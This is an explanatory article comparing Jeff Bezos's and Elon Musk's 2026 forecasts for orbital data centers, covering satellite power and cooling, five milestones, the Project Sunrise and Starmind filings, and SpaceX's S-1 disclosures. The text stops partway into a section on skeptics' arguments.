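# Bezos and Musk on how soon data centers will work in space

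## What was said in May 2026, and what counts as a data center in space

An orbital data center is a satellite or fleet of satellites that carries computer chips, powers them with its own solar panels and does computing work for customers. The idea has drawn money and attention because artificial intelligence chips use a great deal of electricity. The US Department of Energy projects that data centers will account for up to 12 percent of American electricity demand by 2028. A satellite would run on sunlight and need no land or water. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), an explainer from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports three American applications for large fleets of orbital data centers between January and April 2026, and mentions projects in China, the European Union and Japan. Nobody has yet built anything in orbit that competes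 with the big data centers on the ground. In May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, and Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, appeared to disagree about when somebody will.

Musk spoke first, at a dinner in Palo Alto that Forbes gave for its list of 250 American innovators. "Data center in space is much easier than people may think," he told the magazine. *SpaceX's Extraterrestrial Datacenter Vision* (Ashraf, 2026) dates the remark to Tuesday, May 19. The dinner may have taken place the evening before, because a Forbes newsletter of May 19, *Musk Vows Appeal After Losing $150 Billion OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), already quotes from an interview that Musk gave there. SpaceX was then less than a month from its planned stock market listing.

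Musk addressed the difficulty of the plan that evening. He pointed to the more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites that SpaceX already flies, and said the plan broke no laws of physics. In Ashraf's account, he set no date for the first data center.

On May 20, 2026, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Bezos for CNBC's "Squawk Box", live from Blue Origin's rocket factory in Merritt Island, Florida. Sorkin asked how realistic data centers in space were. Bezos called them "very realistic" but said that some of the timelines in circulation, such as two or three years, were very short and probably wrong. Sorkin said that this was Musk's figure, and Bezos replied, "It's probably a little ambitious," according to the transcript that CNBC (2026) published the same day.

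Bezos then defended Musk by saying that a manager who wants something done in six years does well to say three. In context, the six-year figure describes how Musk sets deadlines, and Bezos gave no number of his own. He said that data centers in space would happen, but that he didn't think anyone knew how long they would take. First, he said, energy would have to become a larger part of what a data center costs, and launches would have to become about ten times cheaper.

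Some coverage reversed Bezos's point. On May 26, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast ran the headline *Bezos Says Space-Based Data Centers Two to Three Years Off* (2026), which suggested that he endorsed a timeline he had just called too short. The line directly beneath it reported his argument that current timelines may be "a little ambitious", and the article quoted him correctly. The title of CNBC's video clip correctly applied "ambitious" to the two or three years.

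### What the satellite has to carry

A data center on the ground is a building full of servers with a grid connection, a cooling plant and fiber-optic cables. A satellite needs substitutes for the connection, the plant and the cables. GAO considers the basic components mature, since every satellite already has power, cooling and communications, but calls their use for data centers unproven.

Solar panels supply the power. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1.36 kilowatts to each square meter that faces the sun. A panel that converts a quarter of this into electricity yields about a third of a kilowatt per square meter, so each kilowatt of computing needs about three square meters of panel, before losses.

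Chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. A satellite has neither around it, so over the long term it can shed heat only by giving off infrared radiation from a panel called a radiator. Musk made this sound simple in a video that SpaceX released in June. "You can just radiate to a vacuum," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. GAO lists shedding heat as a possible major engineering challenge. Both statements can be true, because a warm panel in space radiates without any help, but each square meter sheds only a modest amount of heat. A powerful computer therefore needs a big radiator, which a rocket has to lift.

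Radio or laser links replace the cables, and the capacity they need depends on the work. A satellite that photographs the Earth could sort its pictures on board and send down only the useful ones, so it would transmit less than satellites do now. Answering a chatbot's users means sending fairly small amounts of text up and down. But training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging intermediate results at very high speed. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* says that complex training will stay out of reach until chips in space can work together as closely as they do on the ground. GAO likewise thinks that small data centers for processing data gathered in space may be closer to maturity than large ones for training AI.

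Most proposals put the satellites in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, because rockets reach it more cheaply than higher orbits and signals take less time to travel. But a satellite a few hundred kilometers up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and on many paths it spends a third or more of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. During that time it would have to run on heavy batteries or switch off its chips.

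A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that. The satellite travels almost over the poles and follows the line between day and night, with the sun always off to one side. If the orbit kept a fixed orientation, it would lose this alignment over the months as the Earth moves around the sun. But the Earth is slightly thicker at the equator, and the extra pull of that bulge slowly swivels the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the orbit turns about one degree a day, which keeps it aligned with the sun. Engineers call such orbits sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit gets the most sunlight of them. Its panels can produce power continuously except during short eclipses in part of the year.

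### From one rack to a gigawatt

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw, because power limits how many chips can run at once. For a satellite, power draw also determines the size of the solar panels and the radiator.

An average American household uses a little more than one kilowatt, averaged over a year. According to The Decoder, SpaceX's first AI satellite would supply 150 kilowatts for sustained computing, roughly what one rack (a cabinet of servers) of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs. By the arithmetic above, powering that rack would take about 440 square meters of solar panels, about the area of a basketball court.

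A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, or about seven of these satellites. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and the big AI companies now build on that scale on the ground. Fortune (2026) reported in August that SpaceX ended the second quarter of 2026 with 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. To match this in orbit with 150-kilowatt satellites, the company would need more than 9,000 of them, nearly as many as in the Starlink fleet that Musk cited in May. Ashraf reports that at the Forbes dinner Musk spoke of launching a terawatt of computing, a thousand gigawatts, every year. That would take between six and seven million satellites of the first design each year, though fewer if the satellites were larger.

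The phrase "data center in space" covers a wide range of sizes. In November 2026 Google agreed with Blue Origin to launch satellites for Project Suncatcher, its research program on AI chips in orbit. Slashdot's news summary, *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026), calls the satellites data centers and puts the capacity of each at roughly one rack. That is a fair use of the term, but a large data center on the ground holds thousands of racks.

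### Five milestones

Much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from treating quite different events as one. At least five need to be kept apart:

1. **Demonstration.** A satellite shows that chips can run in orbit, without competing with data centers on the ground.
2. **First purpose-built satellite.** A company flies a satellite that it designed from the start as a unit of a computing fleet.
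3. **Large-scale deployment.** A fleet reaches the computing power of big data centers on the ground, which means hundreds of megawatts or more.
4. **Cost parity.** Computing in orbit costs no more than the same computing on the ground.
5. **Most new capacity in orbit.** Companies add more computing power in space each year than they add on Earth.

*Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) cites a report that there have already been about a dozen demonstration satellites for AI. The report is from the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a conference on climate technology. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, says the company is on course to fly its first computing satellite in 2027.

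The later milestones could arrive in a different order from the list. A company with enough money could deploy hundreds of megawatts well before computing becomes cheaper in orbit than on Earth, and the same forum thinks companies may accept some of the launch costs to innovate and gain experience. Cost parity could also come much earlier for some kinds of work than for others. The last milestone is harder to imagine without cost parity, since few customers would keep paying extra for most of their new computing.

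Two forecasts in Giella's article are the better part of a decade apart, but they refer to different milestones. Johnsen expects one satellite in 2027, while Karen Howard, a science and technology director at GAO, expects facilities large enough to replace big data centers on the ground in the mid-2030s. Both may well be right. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* from April adds to the confusion by giving Howard's date for the planned deployment of only "some data center satellites".

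The other pair is Musk and Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing business. In July Musk said that SpaceX would have a large-scale deployment by 2028. In November Garman called it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centers would be economically feasible or practical in the next decade or two. Their outlooks differ, but Musk was predicting what SpaceX will build, and Garman mostly whether orbital data centers can make money. SpaceX could deploy a large fleet by 2028 and lose money on it for ten years, which would make Musk right about the date and support much of Garman's doubt.

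Other disagreements remain after the predictions are sorted by milestone. Musk's 2028 and Howard's mid-2030s are both dates for large-scale deployment, so one of them must be badly off. The gap is wider on cost parity. In a February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, Musk made the prediction in the title, which gives a date of early 2029. The Decoder reports that Bezos expects orbital data centers may need up to 20 years to beat those on the ground on cost. For the last milestone on the list, Musk said in February that in five years, each year's launches would probably carry as much AI computing as the Earth then had in total, according to Fortune (2026).

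The "two or three years" that Sorkin put to Bezos is also best read as the time until cost parity. Neither man said on air which milestone he meant. But Musk had used those words, in a remark that Michigan Public (2026) carried in April, to predict when AI in space would become cheaper than AI on Earth, and both conditions that Bezos then named concern cost.

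## Bezos's case: it will happen, but more slowly

Bezos's argument is about money. When Sorkin asked him about timing, he raised no doubts about whether chips can work in orbit or whether satellites can shed their heat. He sees free energy as the biggest advantage of space. The sun shines on a satellite's panels around the clock, and no weather gets in the way. According to Quartz, a business news site, a solar panel in space has five to eight times the output of an equivalent panel on the ground.

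For now, though, he considers this advantage small. According to CNBC's transcript, he said that energy is typically less than 15 percent of the total cost of ownership for data centers on the ground, and that "15 percent is not a huge number." The total includes chips, the building, energy and upkeep over a data center's life.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a data center on the ground costs $100 million over its life: $60 million for chips, $15 million for energy and $25 million for everything else. An operator who put the same chips in orbit would save the $15 million, because sunlight is free, and part of the $25 million, because a satellite needs no land or building. But the operator would have to pay for rockets and for satellites with solar panels and radiators. Orbit would be cheaper only if the satellites and launches together cost less than the operator saved.

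Bezos named two things that need to change. First, energy must become a larger share of the cost of a data center on the ground. He predicts that it will, because chips now cost far more than electricity and he expects them to get cheaper. If the chips in the example fell to half their price, the total would drop to $70 million and energy would make up 21 percent of it. But the operator would still save the same $15 million, so it is doubtful that a larger share would help much by itself.

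The second condition is that launch costs must come down "by a factor of 10". Bezos gave no current price or dollar target, but he said that Blue Origin was working on this in the factory where he and Sorkin were standing. His company can try to make launches cheaper, but the price of chips depends on chipmakers and on demand from AI companies. Bezos offered no date for either change and said that nobody knows how long the whole thing will take.

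Bezos defends Musk by arguing that one should say three years to get something done in six, which treats the short deadline as a way of managing engineers. By that standard, a project that took twice as long as announced would still be a success, though an investor or customer who had planned around the date might disagree.

Sorkin asked whether data centers in space would change the case for the money now going into data centers on the ground. Bezos didn't think so, because "the timeline is very different". He thought companies would need, in the near term, as much capacity on the ground as they could arrange.

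One Quartz article on the interview misreported the first condition. It listed the two obstacles as the price of AI chips and the cost of launch, and reported that companies would have to keep building on the ground until both fell. Bezos mentioned expensive chips only to explain why energy is such a small part of a data center's cost. Data centers on the ground need the chips too, so their price doesn't put orbit at a particular disadvantage. Quartz's other article on the interview correctly gives his two conditions, which are that energy becomes a larger share of the cost and that launch costs fall tenfold.

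### The forecast he made in Turin

Bezos had been more willing to give numbers seven months earlier. On October 3, 2025, he spoke at Italian Tech Week in Turin with John Elkann, chairman of the carmakers Ferrari and Stellantis. Pollina and Piovaccari (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Data centres in space?*, that Bezos predicted gigawatt-scale data centers would be built in space within 10 to 20 years. He also said they would cost less than those on the ground "in the next couple of decades". Boyle (2025) reported, in *Jeff Bezos sees orbital data centers as 'next step' in space*, that Bezos expected the shift to take more than 10 years, but added, "I bet it's not more than 20 years."

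That puts the first gigawatt data centers in orbit between late 2035 and late 2045, counting from the day he spoke. The forecast covers two of the milestones set out earlier, large-scale deployment and cost parity. It is probably the source of the figure of up to 20 years that The Decoder attributes to him.

The data centers Bezos had in mind in Turin were giant training clusters, the groups of chips that companies use to create new AI models. He thought they would be better off in space because solar power is constant there. There is some sense in this, since training draws a great deal of power for weeks or months and doesn't have to happen near the model's users. But GAO and The Decoder consider training the hardest work to move to orbit. His estimate of 10 to 20 years therefore applies to a very demanding kind of data center, and a smaller fleet that answered chatbot questions could arrive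 much sooner without proving him wrong.

Bezos gave no new number in May 2026 and did not withdraw the old one, so the Turin range is still the best guide to what he expects. He may hold it more loosely than he did, because his tone in May was mild for someone who expected a wait of more than a decade. He called two or three years "a little ambitious", though that would end by the middle of 2029, more than six years before his Turin window opens. His six-for-three remark was about Musk's habits, and even if read as a forecast it would give 2032, which is also too early for Turin. Later in the interview he said that things would probably happen faster than most people think, but Sorkin had just asked him about space in general, including giant mirrors that would light solar farms at night.

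Bezos has since spoken about the subject without adding a date or changing his forecast. On October 8, 2026, *Дата-центры переезжают в космос?* ("Are data centers moving to space?"), from the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru, reported him as saying that Blue Origin was now working on such a project.

Bezos thinks in decades partly because data centers are only one step in a much longer plan. In Turin he said that other kinds of manufacturing would follow them into space. On CNBC he held up a solar cell that Blue Origin had made from imitation moon dust, which has the same composition as real moon dust and contains a lot of silicon. He imagines factories on the moon that make solar cells and send them into space to power data centers there. He says lifting a kilogram off the moon takes 28 times less energy than lifting it off the Earth. Lunar factories would solve part of the launch problem,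 since fewer panels would have to leave the Earth, but they are a long way off. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026), the next phase of Blue Origin's moon-dust program was a demonstration in a simulated lunar environment on Earth, planned for 2026.

### Project Sunrise

Two months before Bezos called the timelines too short, his company Blue Origin asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to build a fleet of orbital data centers. The FCC licenses the radio links of American satellites. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026), dated March 19, covers up to 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise.

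The satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits 500 to 1,800 kilometers up. These orbits would tilt 97 to 104 degrees from the equator, because higher orbits need more tilt to stay aligned with the sun. Each orbital plane would hold roughly 300 to 1,000 satellites, so the full fleet would need about 50 to 170 planes. If each satellite supplied 150 kilowatts, like SpaceX's first design, the fleet would supply about 7.7 gigawatts. A gigawatt data center like those Bezos described in Turin would take nearly 6,700 satellites.

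Blue Origin describes the fleet as "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure", and Bezos likewise told Sorkin that data centers on the ground will still be needed. The company wants to sell computing to the broad AI market. It argues that moving some of the work to orbit would ease the demand for land, water and grid power in American communities.

Blue Origin is more optimistic about cost in its application to the FCC than Bezos, its owner, has been. The company wrote that constant sunlight and the absence of land costs "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity", and that New Glenn, its large reusable rocket, would help make computing available at prices nobody could offer before. Bezos said in May that launches first had to become ten times cheaper. These claims are partly compatible, because marginal cost is the cost of providing a little more of something, and a satellite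 with no electricity bill may be cheap to run even if it was very expensive to build and launch. But customers also have to cover the cost of building and launching it, so the promised prices depend on a launch price that does not exist yet. Bezos's account is more careful, and a company that wants a license has every reason to put the benefits first.

The satellites would send customers' data by laser and use radio only so that controllers on the ground could track them, check their condition and send them commands. The data would pass from satellite to satellite and reach the ground through other networks, mainly TeraWave, a communications constellation that Blue Origin announced in January 2026. According to EconoTimes, TeraWave would have 5,408 satellites, with 5,280 in low Earth orbit and 128 higher up. The higher group would carry up to 6 terabits per second over laser links. Bezos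 told Sorkin that TeraWave would serve a limited number of customers who need very high bandwidth, such as governments, big enterprises and the largest cloud companies.

Blue Origin aims to start launching TeraWave in the last quarter of 2027, if the FCC allows it. It has no such target for Project Sunrise, and the application contains no launch schedule. Project Sunrise can't do much for customers until a good part of TeraWave is working, unless Blue Origin routes the data through somebody else's satellites, which the application leaves open. That makes a large service from Blue Origin by 2028 or 2029 very unlikely, even if everything goes to plan.

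FCC rules normally require an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years of getting a license and the rest within nine. For Project Sunrise, that would mean launching 25,800 satellites in the first six years, or about 12 a day. An operator that misses the deadlines forfeits a bond, which rises from $1 million to $5 million. Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive both the deadlines and the bond. It argued that the rules exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies, whereas Project Sunrise would make only limited use of its frequencies and claim no priority over other users. The FCC was already reconsidering these rules for everyone, so the request is weak evidence that Blue Origin expects to be slow. But a waiver would leave the project without a binding deadline.

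The project was also at an early stage when Blue Origin filed. The company told the FCC that it was still working out the satellite's design and would revise its plan for avoiding space debris as the design matured. It asked the agency to accept the application anyway. Blue Origin had not yet sent the system's details to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates how satellites use radio frequencies.

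By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FCC had approved Project Sunrise. SpaceX is further along. On November 26, Szondy (2026) reported in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the agency had authorized Starmind, SpaceX's planned fleet of up to one million computing satellites.

### What Blue Origin stands to gain

If computing moves to space, Bezos profits from more than Project Sunrise. Blue Origin sells launches, so other companies building orbital data centers are potential customers. Google, for example, agreed in November 2026 to launch its Project Suncatcher satellites with Blue Origin, Slashdot reported. TeraWave could also carry other companies' data.

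He was also about to raise money for Blue Origin, which he had until then financed by selling his Amazon shares. He told Sorkin that it was a good time to think about bringing in outside investors. By July the company was looking for $10 billion at a valuation of $130 billion before the new money, according to The News International's *Blue Origin seeks $130B valuation in first outside funding push* (2026). It raised slightly more than $10 billion. Seattle Flow's *Blue Origin raises over $10B in first outside funding round*, which summarizes a report by the technology news site GeekWire, puts the company's value at over $140 billion and names Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI among the investors. Bezos put in $2 billion himself. In October, SatNews' *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex* (2026) reported that he had confirmed the round and spoken of plans for a stock market listing.

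All this gave him a reason to tell the public that data centers in space are real and on their way. But he was fairly frank about investors, saying in the same interview that they were funding every experiment, good or bad, because they hadn't yet learned to tell the difference.

Bezos also had reasons to play down Musk's dates. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and Sorkin remarked that much of the excitement about the sale came from the idea of moving things to space. A slower race would suit Blue Origin, which is behind. Bezos is also executive chairman of Amazon, which has a huge business in data centers on the ground. Amazon's cloud chief is far more doubtful about putting them in orbit than Bezos is. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that Amazon's satellite unit had urged the FCC to reject SpaceX's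 plan before Blue Origin filed a similar one.

These interests conflict, so it is hard to say which way they would bias him overall. His admission that launches cost ten times too much seems the most trustworthy part, since it is awkward for someone who wants to sell a fleet of 51,600 satellites. But it is also partly a sales pitch, because if launch prices are holding everyone back, the company to invest in is one that builds cheaper rockets.

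On May 28, eight days after the interview, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test at Cape Canaveral. In October, Bezos told Fox News that the company would fly again before the end of the year, according to a transcript that SunkenCiv (2026) posted online in *'GUT PUNCH'*.

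## Musk's case: it is easier than people think, and soon

Musk's argument starts from a shortage of electricity. He made it most fully on February 5, 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. Patel, who published the transcript as *Elon Musk*, opened with the objection that Bezos would raise in May. He said that energy is only 10 to 15 percent of a data center's lifetime cost and that chips are harder to repair in orbit, and he asked why anyone would move them there. Musk answered that the issue was the availability of energy.

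Bezos is therefore comparing a data center in orbit with a running one on the ground, electricity bill included, while Musk is comparing it with one that has chips but no power. The owner of idle chips might pay a good deal extra to get them working, so orbit could attract customers before it became cheaper than the ground. But Musk also predicts that orbit will soon be cheaper outright, and that prediction depends on the rest of his argument.

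### The argument, step by step

Musk first argued that chip production is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is "more or less flat". He said that a utility takes a year just to study a large new connection. Data center owners can build their own gas power plants, but he said that turbine makers were sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast turbine blades and vanes. His AI company, xAI, had trouble getting permits for turbines in Tennessee, so it built a power plant across the border in Mississippi and ran power lines back. He guessed that chips for large clusters would start piling up unused by the end of 2026.

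"Flat" was already a little out of date. In its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, SpaceX reported that American electricity generation grew 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023, but just under 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX also expects to find a lot of power on the ground for itself. On the August earnings call, transcribed in SpaceX (2026), Musk said he expected the company's computing capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027.

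Second, Musk said that a solar panel yields about five times as much power in space as on the ground, where the atmosphere alone cuts output by about 30 percent, and that it needs no batteries in space. Panels for space can also be cheaper to make, because they don't need heavy glass and frames to survive the weather. He concluded that solar power in orbit would cost a tenth of what it costs on Earth.

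That figure covers panels and batteries but not the satellite or the rocket. Musk also called solar cells "farcically cheap", which weakens his case, because getting five times as much electricity from each cell saves an operator less money when cells are cheap. Patel asked why he didn't just cover Nevada in panels, since a terawatt of solar power would take about 1 percent of US land. Musk replied that nobody could get the permits, and later complained of tariffs of several hundred percent on imported panels. Both are real obstacles, but governments could remove them.

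The third step in Musk's argument is that a computing satellite is simpler than a Starlink satellite. SpaceX had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites at the end of June, and each carries several large and complicated antennas. A computing satellite, he said in the June video that The Singju Post transcribed, is mostly solar cells and a radiator, with a few laser links. He also doesn't think repairs will matter much. Chips that are going to fail tend to fail early, so SpaceX can run them on the ground first and launch the ones that still work.

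The Starlink fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can build satellites by the thousand and steer them safely. It is weaker evidence about computing, because no Starlink satellite has to power and cool a full rack of AI chips. Patel pressed Musk on why problems that nobody had ever had to solve, such as radiation and replacing cables with lasers, should be easier than making more turbines. "Again, try doing it and then you'll see," Musk said, and went back to the turbine shortage without addressing the problems in space.

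The last step is Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket. Ashraf reported that at the Forbes dinner in May, Musk estimated Starship could lift roughly 10 million tons to orbit a year. Musk said this would be enough for his terawatt of computing a year, which is twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. SpaceX's Falcon rockets now lift about 2,500 tons a year. The terawatt also assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, the ratio Musk used in February. SpaceX's web page on the project, *STARMIND*, gives 70 kilowatts per ton for the first design, so 10 million tons would carry about 700 gigawatts.

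Musk accepts that all this depends on cheap launches. He told Patel that space wins "the moment your cost of access to space becomes low". On the August call, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that Starship aims to make launches ten times cheaper than on Falcon 9, the same factor Bezos named. So the two men largely agree on how much launch costs must fall, and part of their disagreement is over how soon Starship will achieve it.

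### Chips, and then the Moon

Musk expects to run short of chips once he has enough rockets. He said in June that the industry was heading for perhaps 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year. He wants to exceed that by building Terafab, an enormous chip factory planned with his car company, Tesla. In February he told Patel that a chip factory takes about five years from the start of construction to high-volume production. He also said, "I don't know how to build a fab yet. I'll figure it out." His larger forecasts are for the early 2030s, which leaves him very little time to learn.

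Musk thinks launches from Earth will reach their limit at about a terawatt of computing a year, when rocket fuel becomes hard to supply. Beyond that, he wants to build the satellites on the Moon. Like Bezos, he would make solar cells from lunar soil, which also contains aluminum for radiators. The chips are light enough to bring from Earth. The Moon has no air and weak gravity, so a long electromagnetic track, called a mass driver, could throw finished satellites into space without a rocket. He hopes to reach a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) a year this way.

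Musk justifies the whole plan by pointing out that the Earth catches only about half a billionth of the sun's output, so a civilization that keeps using more energy must eventually collect it in space. This is true, but it doesn't show when that will happen. In the notes on space GPUs that he wrote around the interview, Patel accepts that computing will move to where the energy is if AI keeps growing, but leaves open whether that happens in 2030, 2040 or 2050.

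### The dates he has given

Musk and SpaceX made these forecasts in 2026:

- In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. He probably meant cost parity, as in the remark that Michigan Public carried.
- On February 5 he told Patel that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" in 30 to 36 months, which means between August 2028 and February 2029. This is cost parity and more.
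- In the same interview he said that in five years, so by early 2031, SpaceX would launch more AI computing every year than the Earth had in total. He put this at a few hundred gigawatts a year at least. The milestone is most new capacity in orbit.
- On June 8, in SpaceX's video, he gave targets for large-scale deployment. SpaceX would be launching computing power at a rate of 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028, and maybe 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029.
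- In July he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that SpaceX would have a large-scale deployment by 2028.
- On August 4 he told investors that SpaceX expected to start launching its computing satellites "next year". Johnsen also gave 2027 for the first satellites at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, as Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reported. The milestone is the first purpose-built satellite.

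The June targets are the most useful because the first is due in about a year. Musk also hedged them the most, calling them a best guess, "not a promise", and telling people to take them with a grain of salt.

The 2027 target of 1 gigawatt a year looks out of reach. If each satellite supports 120 kilowatts of computing on average, that rate means about 8,300 satellites a year, or 23 a day. When Musk announced the target, SpaceX had not started building the plant in Bastrop, Texas, where it will make them. He expected the plant to be working at "some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027, and the company's web page says thousands of satellites will start to go up "as soon as late 2027". A few satellites by then seem possible, but not 23 a day within weeks of starting. The July forecast is easier to meet, since a few thousand satellites by the end of 2028 would provide the hundreds of megawatts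 that count as large-scale deployment.

SpaceX has moved the date for its first computing satellite earlier. It said in its S-1 that it expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028", and by August it was saying 2027. Spaceflight schedules usually slip later. The FCC removed one possible cause of delay when it granted a license in November, but the satellite depends on Starship, so a delay to Starship could still make it late.

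Musk's record with deadlines is mixed. According to R&D World, he said Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but by then they covered only part of Austin. The same article credits him with building Colossus, xAI's 100,000-chip data center in Memphis, in 122 days, a job estimated to take 24 months. Colossus seems the closer comparison for a computing project, but xAI could buy most of what it needed, while SpaceX still has to develop both its rocket and its satellite.

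### AI1

The June video also showed SpaceX's first design for a computing satellite, called AI1. With its panels unfolded, it would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across, wider than a Boeing 747. Its chips would draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 kilowatts on average. The Decoder mistakenly gave the peak as the figure for sustained computing. At the 70 kilowatts per ton listed on SpaceX's web page, the satellite would weigh around two tons.

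Most of it is solar panel. SpaceX assumes 250 watts from each square meter, so 150 kilowatts takes 600 square meters. That assumption is more cautious than the earlier rough estimate, which used about 330 watts per square meter.

The radiator is much smaller. It gives off heat from both faces and points its edge at the sun, so it absorbs little sunlight. Musk assumes each square meter can shed about 1,400 watts, so the radiator would need to be about 110 square meters. Liquid carries the heat to it from the chips. Quartz (2026) describes spare pumping loops, in case one fails, and shielding against micrometeoroids, specks of rock that could puncture a pipe. Whether 110 square meters is enough depends on how hot the radiator can run.

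AI1 would fly 600 to 800 kilometers up and send its results by laser, through the Starlink satellites or straight to the ground. A signal takes about 3 milliseconds to cover that distance, so users would hardly notice the delay. SpaceX says the satellite can carry chips from any maker. On the August call, though, Musk described it as an optimized version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 computer and said SpaceX would use the same simplified design in its data centers on the ground.

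Musk showed a rendering of AI1, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) reported. He called it "kind of a draft version of the version 1". Some headlines suggested that AI1 was already flying, including The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026), but the article itself says that SpaceX had unveiled plans.

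A million of these satellites, the most SpaceX has asked to fly, would supply 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is less than an eighth of the terawatt Musk wants to launch every year.

### What SpaceX told investors in writing

The S-1 became public on May 20, 2026, the day of Bezos's interview and a day or two after Musk's remark to Forbes. Parts of it are far less confident than Musk's statements. R&D World quotes its statements that the plans rest on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", and that the time needed to put 100 gigawatts in orbit "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Three weeks later, Musk said it would take 3.5 years to reach a rate of 100 gigawatts a year.

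SpaceX warned investors that it would need many more chips than it could currently buy, that Terafab might fail, and that it did not expect to repair processors in space. It also said that computing satellites would need much larger radiators than Starlink satellites have.

The company's Starmind page, by contrast, says the satellites use "proven technology". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The page is referring to solar panels, laser links and radiators, which have all flown on Starlink satellites. The S-1's warning is about combining them into a large computing fleet, which nobody has done.

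The warnings in SpaceX's S-1 would probably be there even if every engineer at the company expected success. R&D World therefore goes too far when it calls the filing the harshest verdict on the venture because it comes from SpaceX's own lawyers. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to list what could go wrong, and Reuters noted in April, in a report on a draft of the filing, that such lists also shield companies from lawsuits. If the filing leaves out an important risk, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Adding a warning does the company little harm, so its lawyers include nearly everything they can think of.

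An interview carries less legal risk than an S-1, especially when the speaker presents a forecast as his opinion. The law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares. These differences may partly explain why the S-1 gave 2028 and Musk felt free to say 2027 in August. It is hard to tell whether the schedule had sped up or SpaceX had just become less cautious about discussing it.

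The "as early as 2028" date is better evidence than the warnings. It appears in the part of the S-1 meant to attract investors, where SpaceX also wrote that orbital computing would beat computing on the ground in scale and efficiency. The company had a strong incentive to give the earliest date it could defend, and it chose one a year later than it gave in August.

### The merger and the share sale

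SpaceX applied to the FCC for its million satellites in January 2026 and acquired xAI in February. Musk gave computing in space as the reason for the merger. He wrote that moving computing to a place with "vast power and space" was the only logical solution, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), a CNN article.

The merger also gave xAI a richer parent company. The AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion, while Starlink and SpaceX's other communications services made a profit of $4.4 billion. Data centers in orbit gave SpaceX a reason to own an AI developer that was losing so much, which a rocket company otherwise had no obvious reason to do.

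SpaceX's share sale in June raised about $85.7 billion after costs. Ars Technica wrote that SpaceX had tied most of its future value to orbital data centers, so each forecast Musk made about them was also a claim about what the shares were worth. When Collison asked him in February about a possible sale, Musk said, "You can't hype companies that might go public." SpaceX released the AI1 video a few days before the sale, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* called the timing "no accident". By early August the shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak, and Fortune (2026) reported that investors worried Musk had oversold the company's prospects.

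Musk's own interest is a good reason to distrust his cost claims, which outsiders can't check until the satellites are working, but less of a reason to doubt that SpaceX will launch them. He controls the rocket, the satellite factory and an AI company that can use the computing. SpaceX also ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities, so it could afford to build a fleet that lost money.

SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was about $18.4 billion. About $15.8 billion of that went to AI computing infrastructure, all of it on Earth so far. The remaining $2.6 billion had to cover Starship, launch sites, satellite production and ground stations.

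## The doubters' case: a decade or more

Most people who expect a wait of ten years or more accept that computers can work in orbit, but doubt that anyone can put them there cheaply or in large numbers as soon as Musk says. Their best argument is that several slow jobs have to follow one another. A big reusable rocket has to start flying routinely. The satellites will need several rounds of design, and each round has to spend time in orbit before engineers know what to change. Then a factory has to build thousands of them. If each job takes three or four years and they overlap only partly, the work will run into the mid-2030s.

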